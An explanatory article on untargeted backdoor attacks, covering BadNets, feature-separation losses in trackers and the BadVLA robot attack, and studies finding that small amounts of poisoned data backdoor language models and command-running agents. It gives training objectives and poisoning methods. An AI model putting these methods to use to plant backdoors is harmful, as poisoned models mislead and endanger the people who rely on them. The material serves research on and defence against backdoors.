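# Untargeted backdoor attacks that work by feature separation

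## What are a backdoor, a trigger and a feature space?

A backdoor is a hidden flaw that someone deliberately trains into a neural network. The network works as expected on ordinary inputs but makes errors when the input contains a particular pattern or object, called the trigger. Most published backdoors force one chosen output, such as reading every stop sign that carries the trigger as a speed-limit sign. An untargeted backdoor only has to make the answer wrong, and one way to train it is to act on the network's internal representation of the input instead of its final answer. This method is easiest to follow in an image classifier, the kind of network that most backdoor research has studied.

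### Features and logits

An image classifier takes in pixels and returns one class from a fixed list. It helps to cut the network in two. The first part, the feature extractor, usually makes up nearly all of it and turns the image into a vector of numbers, the features. The space in which these vectors lie is the feature space. The second part, the output layer, turns the features into one raw score per class. These scores are the logits. With $\varphi(x)$ for the features of an image $x$, the logits are

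$$z = W\varphi(x) + b$$

where $W$ is a matrix of weights with one row per class and $b$ holds one constant, the bias, per class. A function called softmax then turns logits into probabilities: it raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total. The class with the highest logit wins.

Suppose a toy network has two features and three classes of road sign. A photograph of a stop sign has the features (2, 1). A new photograph of the same sign with a sticker on it has the features (0.5, 3).

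| Class | Weights | Bias | Logit at (2, 1) | Probability | Logit at (0.5, 3) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | (1, 0) | 0 | 2 | 72% | 0.5 | 8% |
| Speed limit | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 27% | 3 | 92% |
| Warning | (−1, −1) | 1 | −2 | 1% | −2.5 | under 1% |

The answer changes from "stop" to "speed limit" only because the image moved in feature space; the output layer is the same in both cases. The shift is (−1.5, 2), a distance of 2.5, and multiplying it by $W$ gives the change in the three logits: −1.5, +2 and −0.5.

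The same arithmetic applies to real backdoors. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) write the features of a triggered input as a shift added to the features of the same input without the trigger. They averaged this shift over many images in backdoored classifiers and multiplied its direction by the output weights. The result had a large positive entry for the attacker's target class and small entries for the others.

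The size of the logits matters as well as their order. Doubling all three logits of the clean stop sign keeps "stop" the highest but raises its probability from 72% to 88%. In *CUBA*, Wu and Zhang (2025) point out that ordinary backdoor training keeps raising the logit of the wanted class, so backdoored networks tend to be overconfident on triggered inputs.

### The BadNets experiments

The US standards agency NIST (2025) counts *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) as the first backdoor poisoning attack. The paper's first experiment used a small network that reads handwritten digits and computes ten logits from 512 features. Gu and colleagues picked training images at random and made copies with a bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner, where the original images are always dark. They gave each copy a false label and added the copies to the training set.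 Examples altered this way are called poisoned training samples, and the class named by the false label is called the target class.

The experiment covered all 90 pairings of a true digit with a different target digit. With the single-pixel trigger, the error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network trained on unpoisoned data, so testing on ordinary digits would not have revealed the backdoor. On triggered digits, the network missed the target class at most 0.09% of the time.

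A second experiment used photographs of American road signs. The trigger was a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and the backdoored network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for the unpoisoned network. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign and photographed it. The network classified the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

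One can picture a backdoored network as two networks side by side, one that classifies signs and one that detects the trigger, with a last layer that lets the second override the first. The attacker in *BadNets* cannot add a second network because the user has fixed the architecture, so training has to find weights that make a single network do both jobs. In one of the sign networks, Gu and colleagues found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. The false labels were enough to produce this separate mark in the network's internal representation, even though the attacker did not explicitly train for one.

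### The ordinary backdoor objective

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, write this kind of training as one minimisation over two sums. In slightly simplified notation:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{M} L\big(f_\theta(\tilde{x}_j),\, \tilde{y}_j\big)\right)$$

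$\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases that training can adjust, and $f_\theta(x)$ for the class probabilities that the network computes for an input $x$. The first sum runs over the $N$ clean samples, each an image $x_i$ with its correct label $y_i$. The second runs over the $M$ poisoned samples, each an image $\tilde{x}_j$ containing the trigger, with a label $\tilde{y}_j$ that is false in *BadNets*. The loss $L$ measures how badly a prediction fits a label. Training looks for $\theta^{*}$, the value of $\theta$ that makes the total as small as possible ("arg min").

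For classifiers, $L$ is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the label. In the toy example, the clean stop sign has a loss of 0.33. Suppose the photograph with the sticker is labeled "speed limit". If the network ignores the sticker, the features stay at (2, 1), "speed limit" gets 27%, and the loss on this sample is 1.33. If the sticker moves the features to (0.5, 3), the loss drops to 0.08, while the loss on the clean photograph is still 0.33. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the network to respond to the sticker without pushing it to get worse at clean signs. This is how a network can carry a backdoor and still pass an ordinary accuracy test.

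The balance between the two sums depends on the number of poisoned samples. When Gu and colleagues poisoned a larger share of the digit data, the model made more errors on clean images, and the attack failed less often on triggered ones. An attacker who chooses the loss function can set the balance directly by multiplying each sum by a coefficient, as Wu and Zhang do.

### Two levels of access

In a data-only attack, the attacker can supply the poisoned samples in that formula and nothing else. In a training-control attack, the attacker runs the training and can change everything in it, including $L$. Other sources use different terms for this split. Guo and colleagues speak of partial and full control, while *The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes poisoning-based from model-supply attacks. NIST lists control of training data separately from control of the model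 and of the source code.

Data-only attacks are a concern when models are trained on scraped data. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum et al., 2021) cites two datasets, of about 9 million and 233 million samples, that were drawn from a wide range of sources, many of them unknown, and are too large for anyone to vet properly. Adding poisoned samples to such a dataset can be cheap. Many image-text datasets are lists of links, and *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) describes how an attacker can buy expired domains that the links still point to and so control what later downloaders receive.

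An attacker may need very little poisoned data to plant a backdoor. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed in documents where gibberish follows a trigger phrase. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger from 250 such documents, even though these made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

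In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned at most 0.1% of a pretraining corpus, then trained the resulting models on clean data to act as agents that issue computer commands. The backdoor, which makes the agent run a command of the attacker's choice, survived all the later training. The poisoned models scored within one point of the clean ones on ordinary benchmarks, so the benchmarks did not reveal the backdoor.

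An attacker who can change only the training data has no control over how the victim uses it. Schwarzschild and colleagues retested an image backdoor whose poisoned samples show no visible trigger. It succeeded 69% of the time in roughly its original setting, but as low as 18% of the time on ResNet-18, a more widely used network.

Training-control attacks are possible when someone other than the user trains the model. Gu and colleagues describe an outsourcing scenario in which a user sends a network design and a dataset to a contractor, gets back trained weights, and accepts them if accuracy on a held-out set is high enough. The contractor can poison the data, alter the training settings or set the weights by hand. Downloading a trained model from a public repository carries the same risk. Both situations are fairly common because training a large network costs more than many users can afford.

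An attacker needs control of training to use a feature-separation loss, a training term that rewards distance between the features of a triggered input and those of its clean counterpart. The ordinary loss $L$ takes one prediction and one label at a time, so no choice of image and label can specify that two images should be far apart in feature space. That distance depends on both images and on the features the network computes for them at that moment in training. The attacker therefore has to run both images through the current network, measure the distance and use the result to update the weights.

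*Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) uses a loss of this kind, so it assumes an attacker who controls both the data and the training algorithm and then releases the model for download. *BadVLA* (2025), which attacks networks that steer robots from camera images and written instructions, assumes an attacker who runs a paid training service and can change the loss but not the architecture.

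An attacker who controls only the data can also work with features. Feng and colleagues tune a trigger on a stand-in network so that the features of poisoned images land near the centre of the target class. But the victim then trains a different network and chooses the loss, so any separation that appears in that network is a by-product, like the trigger neurons in *BadNets*, and the attacker cannot increase it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) makes the general point that poisoning acts on a model only indirectly, through the data.

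The attacker's access also determines what a defender can inspect. In a data-only attack, whoever trains the model is also a victim and can search the dataset for poisoned samples. In a training-control attack, Guo and colleagues note, the user can act only after receiving the model, by examining the model or its inputs. A defender against feature separation is in this second, weaker position.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

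Testers evaluate a backdoored classifier by its clean accuracy and its attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs it classifies correctly. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the attack reaches its goal. For a backdoor with a target class, this is the share assigned to that class, excluding images whose true class is already the target. For an untargeted backdoor, it is the share classified incorrectly.

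Clean accuracy and attack success rate must be adapted for tasks other than classification. Souly and colleagues also trained a backdoor that switches a language model from English to German. Clean accuracy is then the share of outputs that do not switch when the trigger is absent, and the attack success rate is the share that do when it is present. Rates from different papers may not be comparable even when they share a name. Hu and colleagues report a headline rate of 92.7% for their largest model, but they count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the malicious command.

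A backdoor attack has to be judged on the model's performance both with and without the trigger, as the robot experiments in *BadVLA* show. The unmodified robot model completed 96.7% of the tasks in one test suite, whether or not the trigger, a coloured block, was in view. Two comparison attacks, one using poisoned data and one using an altered loss, reduced task success to 0.0% with the block in view, a perfect result if only triggered inputs are counted. But success also fell to 0.0% without the block, so any user would have noticed that the robot didn't work. The BadVLA model completed 95.0% of tasks without the block and none with it.

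To keep wrecked models from scoring well, *BadVLA* builds clean performance into its attack success rate:

$$\text{ASR} = \min\left(1,\ \left(1 - \frac{S_{\text{trig}}}{\hat{S}_{\text{trig}}}\right)\cdot\frac{S_{\text{clean}}}{\hat{S}_{\text{clean}}}\right)$$

$S$ is the attacked model's task success rate, with or without the trigger, and $\hat{S}$ is the same rate for the unmodified model. The comparison attacks score 0 because their $S_{\text{clean}}$ is 0. BadVLA scores 95.0/96.7, or 98.2%. The robot never succeeded in a triggered run, so the missing 1.8% reflects the small loss on clean tasks. Under the usual definition, it would represent triggered runs in which the robot succeeded.

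A third useful figure is the error rate of a network without the backdoor on inputs that contain the trigger. In one of the road-sign experiments, Gu and colleagues gave randomly chosen wrong labels to signs with the yellow square. The backdoored network correctly classified 86.4% of clean signs and 1.3% of marked ones, an untargeted attack success rate of 98.7%. The unpoisoned network correctly classified 90.0% of clean signs and 82.0% of marked ones. It misclassified 18.0% of the marked signs even though its training data never included the square, so part of the 98.7% would have occurred without a backdoor.

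## How does an untargeted backdoor differ from a targeted one?

Targeted and untargeted backdoors differ in which answers count as a success once the trigger is present. Let $C(x)$ be the class with the highest logit for an image $x$, $y$ the true class, $\tilde{x}$ the same image with the trigger, and $t$ the target class. Either attacker wants $C(x) = y$ on clean images. On triggered images, the goals are

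$$\text{targeted:}\quad C(\tilde{x}) = t \qquad\qquad \text{untargeted:}\quad C(\tilde{x}) \neq y$$

With ten classes, one answer satisfies the targeted condition and nine satisfy the untargeted one. The untargeted condition depends only on the true class, which a labelled dataset already supplies, so the attacker doesn't have to pick an output. The trigger only has to make the correct class unlikely enough that another class has the highest logit. For example, if a trigger cut the toy stop sign's "stop" logit from 2 to 0 and left the others unchanged, the model would predict "speed limit", which has a logit of 1.

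*BadVLA* states its goal for robot models in the same way, as a quantity for the attacker to minimise:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(a^{*} \mid x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_\theta(a^{*} \mid \tilde{x})\big]$$

Here $a^{*}$ is the correct action, $f_\theta(a^{*} \mid x)$ is the probability the model gives it, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the data. The left-hand term shrinks as the correct action becomes more likely without the trigger. The right-hand term shrinks as that action becomes less likely with the trigger, and neither term includes a wrong action. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

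Some tasks, such as object tracking, have no classes. An object tracker follows one object through a video by drawing a box around it in each frame, and a loss measures how far its boxes are from the true ones. In their tracking paper, Li and colleagues call a backdoor successful if the average loss is at most $\beta$ on clean videos and at least $\alpha$ higher on triggered videos, regardless of where the wrong boxes end up.

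Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, do something similar for agents that learn to play Atari games by trial and error, but use the total reward instead of the loss. They also require that an agent without the backdoor score about the same whether or not the trigger is on the screen.

### Reading the success rate

An untargeted attack would succeed 90% of the time if it only made a ten-class network guess at random on triggered images. A targeted backdoor that made the network assign every triggered image to one class would have the same untargeted success rate if each class made up a tenth of the test images, because the network would be right only on images that belonged to the target class. With two classes, the targeted and untargeted goals are the same for any given image, because there is only one wrong answer.

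Errors unrelated to the backdoor can raise the figure further, as they did for the marked road signs. Wu and Zhang count every wrong answer on a triggered image as a success, though one of their backdoored models, a 100-class classifier, gets only 74.6% of clean images right. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026) count only images that the network classifies correctly without the trigger. Li, Bai and colleagues (2022) report both rates in *Untargeted Backdoor Watermark*, and one of their models misclassified 74% of all triggered photographs but only 60% of those it got right without the trigger.

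An experiment by Corallo and colleagues shows how much harder the targeted condition can be to meet. Their system reads a handwritten digit from an image, and a fixed logic program then adds it to a second digit, which the system receives as a plain number. The attacker can put a trigger in the image but cannot change the second digit or the program. If the attacker wants the answer 9, a trigger that makes the network read "4" works only when the second digit is 5, or about one time in ten. The three working attacks succeeded 9.8% to 9.9% of the time, compared with 86% to nearly 100% on an ordinary network that had no logic program and could learn the wrong sum directly.

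When the program multiplied instead, attacks with a target of 13 never succeeded, because no two digits have that product. Attacks with a target of 0 succeeded at least 91% of the time, because anything multiplied by zero is zero. An untargeted attack on the sum has no such obstacle, because every misread digit makes the answer wrong. Corallo and colleagues found that the logic blocked many targeted attacks but gave only limited protection against untargeted ones.

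### From one target to none

Several published attacks fall between having a single target class and having no target. The table shows what each would do with a triggered image of a handwritten 4.

| Backdoor | Answers that count as a success | Does the attacker know the answer in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed target, here 7 | 7 | Yes, it is 7 for every digit |
| All-to-all, each digit to the next | 5 | Yes, it follows from the true digit |
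| Target chosen afresh for each input | The digit the attacker picks this time | Yes, the choice of trigger settles it |
| Random errors within a chosen subset, here 3 and 5 | 3 or 5 | Only that it will be one of the two |
| Random errors over all classes | Any digit except 4 | No |

The output is "random" only in the sense that it varies unpredictably between images with the same true class and trigger. One triggered 4 may be classified as a 3 and another as an 8. A trained classifier normally gives the same image the same answer every time, so an attacker who kept a copy of the model could find the answer for a particular image by running it through the copy beforehand.

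Gu and colleagues trained the all-to-all version on handwritten digits. The network gave the intended next digit on more than 99% of triggered images, and its average error on clean images was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for the clean network. Researchers disagree about what to call this. Gu and colleagues describe swapping two labels as an example of a targeted attack, whereas Corallo and colleagues use "untargeted" for any fixed all-to-all mapping. *BadBone* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which plants backdoors in image models that other people adapt to new tasks, uses the word both for relabelling to the next class and for relabelling to a random wrong class. A fixed mapping can serve an untargeted goal, since all its answers are wrong, but its errors are as predictable as those of a backdoor with a single target. Readers therefore can't infer how a model behaves just because a paper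 calls the attack "untargeted".

An attacker who wants a different target for each input needs a different trigger for each target. Early versions offered few choices: one used the strength of a single trigger to select among up to four classes, and another used the three colour channels of an image. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, extended the choice to every class. The attacker trains a second network, a trigger generator, alongside the classifier. The generator takes an image $x$ and a desired class $c$ and computes a faint pattern $g(c, x)$ to add to the image, with a limit on how much any pixel may change. The condition for success is

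$$C\big(x + g(c, x)\big) = c \quad \text{for every class } c$$

The classifier and the generator are trained together, but the generator is updated less often because constant changes to the triggers made training very slow. Doan and colleagues report success rates of 100% in several experiments. They also tried using a separate ready-made trigger for each class, but either clean accuracy dropped too far or the attack didn't work well enough.

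Marksman requires the attacker to control training. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) achieves a similar goal by poisoning data alone. The attack uses a public image model to find 30 directions in feature space that separate the classes well, and gives each class a 30-bit code. Each bit records whether the class lies above or below the average along one direction. The trigger is this code, printed in a corner of the image as a small grid of black and white squares. Classes with similar features get similar codes, so poisoned samples for one class also help the victim's network learn the triggers for other classes.

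On a dataset with 1,000 classes, 2,000 poisoned images (0.16% of the data) were enough for the trigger to produce the chosen class 80.1% of the time. A comparison attack that gave each class an unrelated random patch succeeded 0.1% of the time. With 8,000 poisoned images, the comparison attack did better, reaching 100% against 95.7%, because 30 bits were too few to distinguish all the classes. On 6,000 classes, Schneider and colleagues reached 47.3% with 12,000 poisoned images. A later attack, *IU* (2026), replaces the visible grid with an invisible trigger.

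These attacks can produce any class, as untargeted backdoors can, but the attacker controls which one. Wu and Zhang describe Marksman as many backdoors injected into one model. That seems right, because once the attacker has chosen the trigger, the attack succeeds only if the model outputs the class that trigger is meant to produce.

The last two rows of the table show Wu and Zhang's own attack, CUBA. Its full-range version succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class, while its narrow-range version succeeds only if the output is one of a few wrong classes near the true one. In a ten-class test with two permitted classes, the narrow-range version succeeded on 99.7% of triggered images. Random guessing would have picked one of those two classes about 20% of the time, so the attacker can control the range of wrong answers without controlling which one the model gives.

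### Adversarial perturbations

An attacker can also cause unchosen errors in a network that nobody has tampered with. An adversarial example is an input with a small change, computed so that the network gets it wrong. Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022), in *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, write the untargeted version as a search for the change $r$ that makes the loss on the true class as large as possible. In the notation used so far,

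$$\max_{r}\; L\big(f_\theta(x + r),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert r \rVert < \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ keeps the change small. The condition for success is the same as for an untargeted backdoor, $C(x + r) \neq y$. But the search runs over $r$ and leaves the weights $\theta$ untouched, whereas backdoor training changes $\theta$. A backdoor attacker does the work before the model goes into use and can then apply a ready-made trigger to any input. Most adversarial attacks need a new computation for each image.

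The closest relative of an untargeted backdoor is a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes a network misclassify many different images. The attacker doesn't need a new pattern for each image, but can't choose what the pattern looks like because it is calculated from the finished network. A backdoor attacker can choose the trigger in advance, such as a yellow Post-it note, and train the network to respond to it.

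Wu and Zhang claim two more advantages for backdoors, a higher success rate and persistence. They list the success rates of universal perturbations as "moderate" without measuring them. Persistence is a limited advantage because, although the change to the weights is permanent, the trigger still has to be present in every input the attacker wants misclassified.

Gu and colleagues distinguish backdoors from adversarial examples partly by their origin. They compare adversarial examples to bugs in a network nobody has tampered with, whereas an attacker inserts a backdoor. They expected backdoors to remain a threat even if those bugs were fixed, because neural networks are meant to recognise particular properties of an input and treat that input differently.

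A backdoor may also change how a network responds to adversarial examples, though the evidence conflicts. Mu and colleagues ran untargeted adversarial attacks on ten-class image classifiers. On a clean network, the wrong answers were spread evenly over the classes. On networks with a targeted backdoor, more than 40% of the adversarial examples landed in the backdoor's target class, compared with the 11% expected from an even spread over nine wrong classes. Mu and colleagues also proved, for a simple linear classifier, that a substantial part of the adversarial change must point in the same direction as the trigger. Abad and colleagues ran a similar test on the same dataset with several types of trigger. Their attack caused many errors but did not favour the target class. They concluded that, for most inputs, the backdoor's region of feature space is not the nearest one that produces an error.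 The effect therefore seems to depend on the set-up, so a backdoor won't necessarily show up in this way.

### What the attacker gives up

An untargeted backdoor doesn't let the attacker choose which wrong answer the model gives. Wu and Zhang call a purely untargeted backdoor "self-weakening" because the ability to dictate an answer is what makes a backdoor powerful. *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) likewise rates targeted attacks as more malicious. An untargeted backdoor can also require more poisoned training data. In the Atari experiments, Kiourti and colleagues could ruin an agent's play with a targeted backdoor by poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states, but had to poison more for an untargeted one.

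Li and colleagues use this weakness as an advantage in their watermark paper. A dataset owner plants a backdoor in their data before publishing it. To check whether someone has trained a model on the data without permission, the owner can add the trigger to some test images and see whether the model's confidence in the correct class drops sharply. In one test, confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 fell by an average of 0.76 for a model trained on the marked data and by 0.002 for one that wasn't. A targeted backdoor could serve the same purpose, but anyone who discovered the trigger could then choose the model's answers. Li and colleagues call their watermark harmless because an untargeted backdoor doesn't allow this.

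"Harmless" is too strong a word for the untargeted watermark. The version that needs false labels made a ten-class classifier misclassify 92.3% of triggered images, and anyone who knew the trigger could cause those errors. The paper acknowledges that an attacker could misuse the method but describes the threat as minor.

How much the lack of a target class matters depends on what the attacker wants. To open a door locked by a face-recognition system, an attacker has to be recognised as a person with access, so being mistaken for a random stranger is useless. Someone trying to avoid a watchlist doesn't need a target class, because any wrong name will do.

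Tracking and robot control are often closer to the watchlist case. In their tracking paper, Li and colleagues argue that making an object escape the tracker is more threatening than forcing a particular label. Yiming Li was also first author of the watermark paper, which appeared the same year. The two assessments are compatible because the tasks differ, and a tracker fails at its only task once it loses the object. Kiourti and colleagues make the same point about control, using the example of a self-driving car that steers at random when the trigger appears.

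Failures also differ in how much harm they do. The success rate in *BadVLA* would count both a robot arm that stops and an arm that hits someone, and an attacker with no target cannot choose between them. Kiourti and colleagues come closer to measuring harm by counting how many consecutive screens must carry the trigger before the agent loses a life. An untargeted backdoor works about as well as a targeted one for an attacker who wants disruption. It is a poor substitute when the attacker needs a particular outcome, unless there are few possible errors or the attacker can first test inputs on a copy of the model.

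### Who was first?

The papers make conflicting claims about which untargeted backdoor attack came first. The watermark paper by Li and colleagues describes itself as the first attempt at untargeted backdoor attacks and says that, to their knowledge, all existing ones are targeted. Yet it cites the tracking paper, which calls its attack untargeted. The tracking paper claims only to present the first backdoor attack on object trackers and related video tasks. Three years later, Wu and Zhang wrote that they believed all existing backdoor attacks were targeted, and presented CUBA as the first untargeted attack with any control over the errors.

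The idea of an untargeted backdoor predates all of these papers. Gu and colleagues defined both targeted and untargeted backdoors in 2017, and tested the untargeted kind in a road-sign experiment with random wrong labels. Kiourti and colleagues tested untargeted backdoors in game-playing agents in 2019. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, a 2020 survey, more carefully described backdoor attacks as "usually targeted".

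Wu and Zhang's statement is easier to defend if "untargeted" refers to the pattern of errors and not to the attacker's goal. They argue that earlier attacks, even elaborate ones, tie each trigger to a predetermined result, and that the one earlier untargeted attack they tested sent most images of a class to a single wrong class. But the random-label experiment does not fit their description, because Gu and colleagues did not set a predetermined wrong answer for each sign. Gu and colleagues reported only how often the network was right, so it is unclear whether its errors were spread over both of the wrong classes or fell mostly into one.

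## How does maximising feature distance produce a wrong answer?

Feature separation needs no false labels, whereas training a backdoor with random wrong labels, as Gu and colleagues did for road signs, requires one for every poisoned sample. The attacker trains the feature extractor to compute very different features for an image with and without the trigger, and trains the rest of the network on clean images only. The later layers therefore learn to turn the features of clean images into correct answers, but never learn to do this for the features of triggered images.

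### Separation in an object tracker

The trackers that Li and colleagues attacked run two images through the same feature extractor. One image, the template, shows the object to follow and comes from the first frame of the video. The other, the search region, is the part of the current frame where the object is likely to be. The later layers compare the two sets of features, score candidate boxes and pick one.

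Li and colleagues first tried the tracking equivalent of false labels. They added the trigger to some training frames and flipped the labels of the candidate boxes, so that boxes on the object counted as background and boxes on the background counted as the object. In two of the three trackers, the loss on the flipped labels kept falling, but the features of triggered frames stayed close to those of clean frames, and the attack worked less well. These two trackers have extra output branches, such as one that finds the exact position of the box, and the flipped labels affect only the branch that scores boxes. All the branches use the same features, so changing the features affects all of them.

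The feature loss does this directly. With $x$ for the search region, $z$ for the template and $\varphi$ for the feature extractor, it is

$$L_{\text{feat}} = \lVert \varphi(x) - \varphi(\tilde{x}) \rVert_1 + \lVert \varphi(z) - \varphi(\tilde{z}) \rVert_1$$

where a tilde marks the version with the trigger. The subscript 1 stands for the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two vectors, coordinate by coordinate. The sticker on the toy stop sign moved its features from (2, 1) to (0.5, 3), an L1 distance of 1.5 + 2 = 3.5.

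Training alternates between two kinds of step. One updates the feature extractor to increase $L_{\text{feat}}$, using a small random share of the training frames. The other updates the tracker to reduce the ordinary tracking loss on clean frames, which keeps the features of those frames usable. Li and colleagues use a lower learning rate for the feature steps, so each one changes the parameters less. This has much the same effect as giving the feature loss a smaller weight in a combined objective.

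### The two stages of BadVLA

*BadVLA* divides a robot model into three parts. A perception module turns the camera image into features, a backbone combines them with the instruction, and an action module produces the movement. In the first stage of the attack, only the perception module changes. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \varphi_\theta(x_i) - \varphi_{\text{ref}}(x_i) \rVert_2^2 \;-\; \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \varphi_\theta(\tilde{x}_i) - \varphi_\theta(x_i) \rVert_2^2$$

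Here $\varphi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a copy of the original network that never changes, and $\varphi_\theta$ is the version in training. The distance is now squared Euclidean distance, the sum of the squared differences between coordinates. The reference term, on the left, grows when the features of clean images drift from their original positions. The separation term, on the right, is subtracted, so the total falls as the distance between triggered and clean features grows. The number $\alpha$ sets how much separation counts.

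If the attacker left out the separation term, the best solution would be an exact copy of the original model, with a loss of zero and no backdoor.

The reference term penalises two shortcuts that training could otherwise use to increase the separation. Training could move the clean features instead of the triggered ones, or it could scale up all the features. Doubling every feature quadruples the squared distance without making the network any more sensitive to the trigger. In either case, the later layers would receive unfamiliar features from ordinary images, and the robot would fail whether or not the trigger was there.

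Li and colleagues have no reference model. Their tracking loss does a similar job more loosely, since it lets clean features move as long as the later layers adapt. In BadVLA's first stage the later layers are fixed and cannot adapt, so it makes sense to hold the clean features where they were. (An appendix to *BadVLA* describes the reference term as aligning the *triggered* features with the reference model. That would work against the separation, and it contradicts the equation, which aligns the clean ones.)

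In the second stage, the attacker freezes the perception module and trains the backbone and action module on clean demonstrations, using the ordinary loss. This repairs the damage from the first stage, which the reference term limits but doesn't prevent. In a test without the second stage, the robot completed no tasks even on clean inputs. Freezing the perception module protects the backdoor. The clean demonstrations contain no triggered images, so the loss wouldn't keep clean and triggered features apart, and training the perception module further could bring them back together.

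### Why the separation term needs no label

The separation term compares two features from the same network, one for the clean input and one for the triggered input. The clean feature replaces the correct answer in this comparison because the later layers already turn it into that answer. The attacker would need a label only to choose a target for the triggered feature, and an untargeted attack has no target. BadVLA's first stage therefore uses images and instructions without recorded actions.

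BadVLA's stated goal is to make the correct action improbable when the trigger is present, but its first-stage loss uses feature distance as a substitute and contains neither actions nor probabilities. Whether a larger distance lowers the probability of the correct action depends on what the later layers do with the displaced features.

According to *BadVLA*, the failure occurs because the later layers receive only the features of clean images during the second stage of training, so they learn correct actions for only one region of feature space. The features of a triggered image fall outside that region, where training has not directly constrained the output, and the robot's movements become incoherent or drift away from the task.

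This explanation is plausible for robots, but an unconstrained output can still be right. OpenVLA, one of the models attacked, describes each movement with seven numbers, each chosen from 256 possible values, and a task can take hundreds of movements. Arbitrary outputs would almost never complete the task, so the attacker doesn't need to steer them. A three-class classifier with arbitrary outputs, however, would still be right about a third of the time.

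Separating features causes failure more directly in a tracker, because the network matches two sets of features. If the trigger appears only in the first frame, the template's features move while the search region's don't, and the match breaks down. If the trigger appears in both images, both sets of features move, and the loss doesn't determine whether they still match.

There is some independent evidence about what happens in the later layers of a robot model. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TrustVLA*, examined BadVLA models patch by patch. These models represent each small patch of the camera image by a vector, called a token. Fu and colleagues passed the tokens at every layer through the model's output layer and calculated an uncertainty score for each:

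$$u = \frac{V}{E + 2V}$$

$V$ is the number of possible outputs, and $E$ is the total evidence, the sum of $e$ raised to each output score. The uncertainty varied across the scene on clean images but became almost the same everywhere in the late layers on triggered images.

They suggest that the trigger activates one shared direction in the model's internal vectors, which adds the same large amount of evidence to every token. Suppose two patches have evidence of $1V$ and $8V$, with uncertainties of 0.33 and 0.10. Adding $50V$ to both changes the uncertainties to 0.019 and 0.017. The difference between the patches almost disappears, and so does much of the information about where things are in the scene.

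This fits the idea that the later layers fail because they lose information about the scene, but it only sketches a mechanism. Fu and colleagues say their argument gives sufficient conditions, not a law that holds for every architecture. They also found the same pattern in INFUSE, a robot backdoor that uses a different injection method, so the pattern isn't peculiar to the separation loss.

### A toy example in which distance is not enough

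Consider a classifier with two features, three classes and no biases. The weight vectors of the classes all have length 1 and point in directions 120 degrees apart:

$$w_1 = (1,\, 0), \qquad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \qquad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

A clean image of class 1 has the features (4, 0). The attacker trains the feature extractor so that the trigger moves them by 6 units. The table compares a move to the right with a move to the left.

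| Features | Distance moved | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Logit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0), clean | 0 | 4 | −2 | −2 | Class 1 |
| (10, 0) | 6 | 10 | −5 | −5 | Class 1 |
| (−2, 0) | 6 | −2 | 1 | 1 | Class 2 or 3, tied |

Both moves have an L1 distance of 6 and a squared distance of 36, so both feature-separation losses reward them equally. The move to (−2, 0) makes the answer wrong by cutting the probability of class 1 from 99.5% to 2.4%, but the move to (10, 0) makes the network more certain of the correct answer.

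The point (10, 0) may also be far outside the region that clean images occupy. If the training images of class 1 all had features near (4, 0), the output layer would not have been trained on anything like (10, 0), but it would still classify the point correctly. Unfamiliar features therefore don't guarantee an error any more than distance does.

The classifier predicts class 1 whenever the features lie within 60 degrees of that class's weight vector. If the features move 6 units from (4, 0), about 53% of the possible directions end inside this wedge and leave the answer unchanged. That share approaches one third as the distance grows. But a move of only 3.5 units causes an error if it goes straight toward the nearest edge of the wedge.

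What decides the matter is how far the features move in a direction that the output layer uses to tell the true class from another. Write $\delta = \varphi(\tilde{x}) - \varphi(x)$ for the shift, $y$ for the true class and $z$ for the clean logits. The answer becomes wrong if, for at least one other class $k$,

$$(w_k - w_y)\cdot\delta \;>\; z_y - z_k$$

The right-hand side is the clean margin, the true class's lead over class $k$. Here it is 4 − (−2) = 6. Moving left contributes 9 towards class 2, which is more than the margin, so class 2 overtakes the true class. Moving right contributes −9 and widens the true class's lead to 15.

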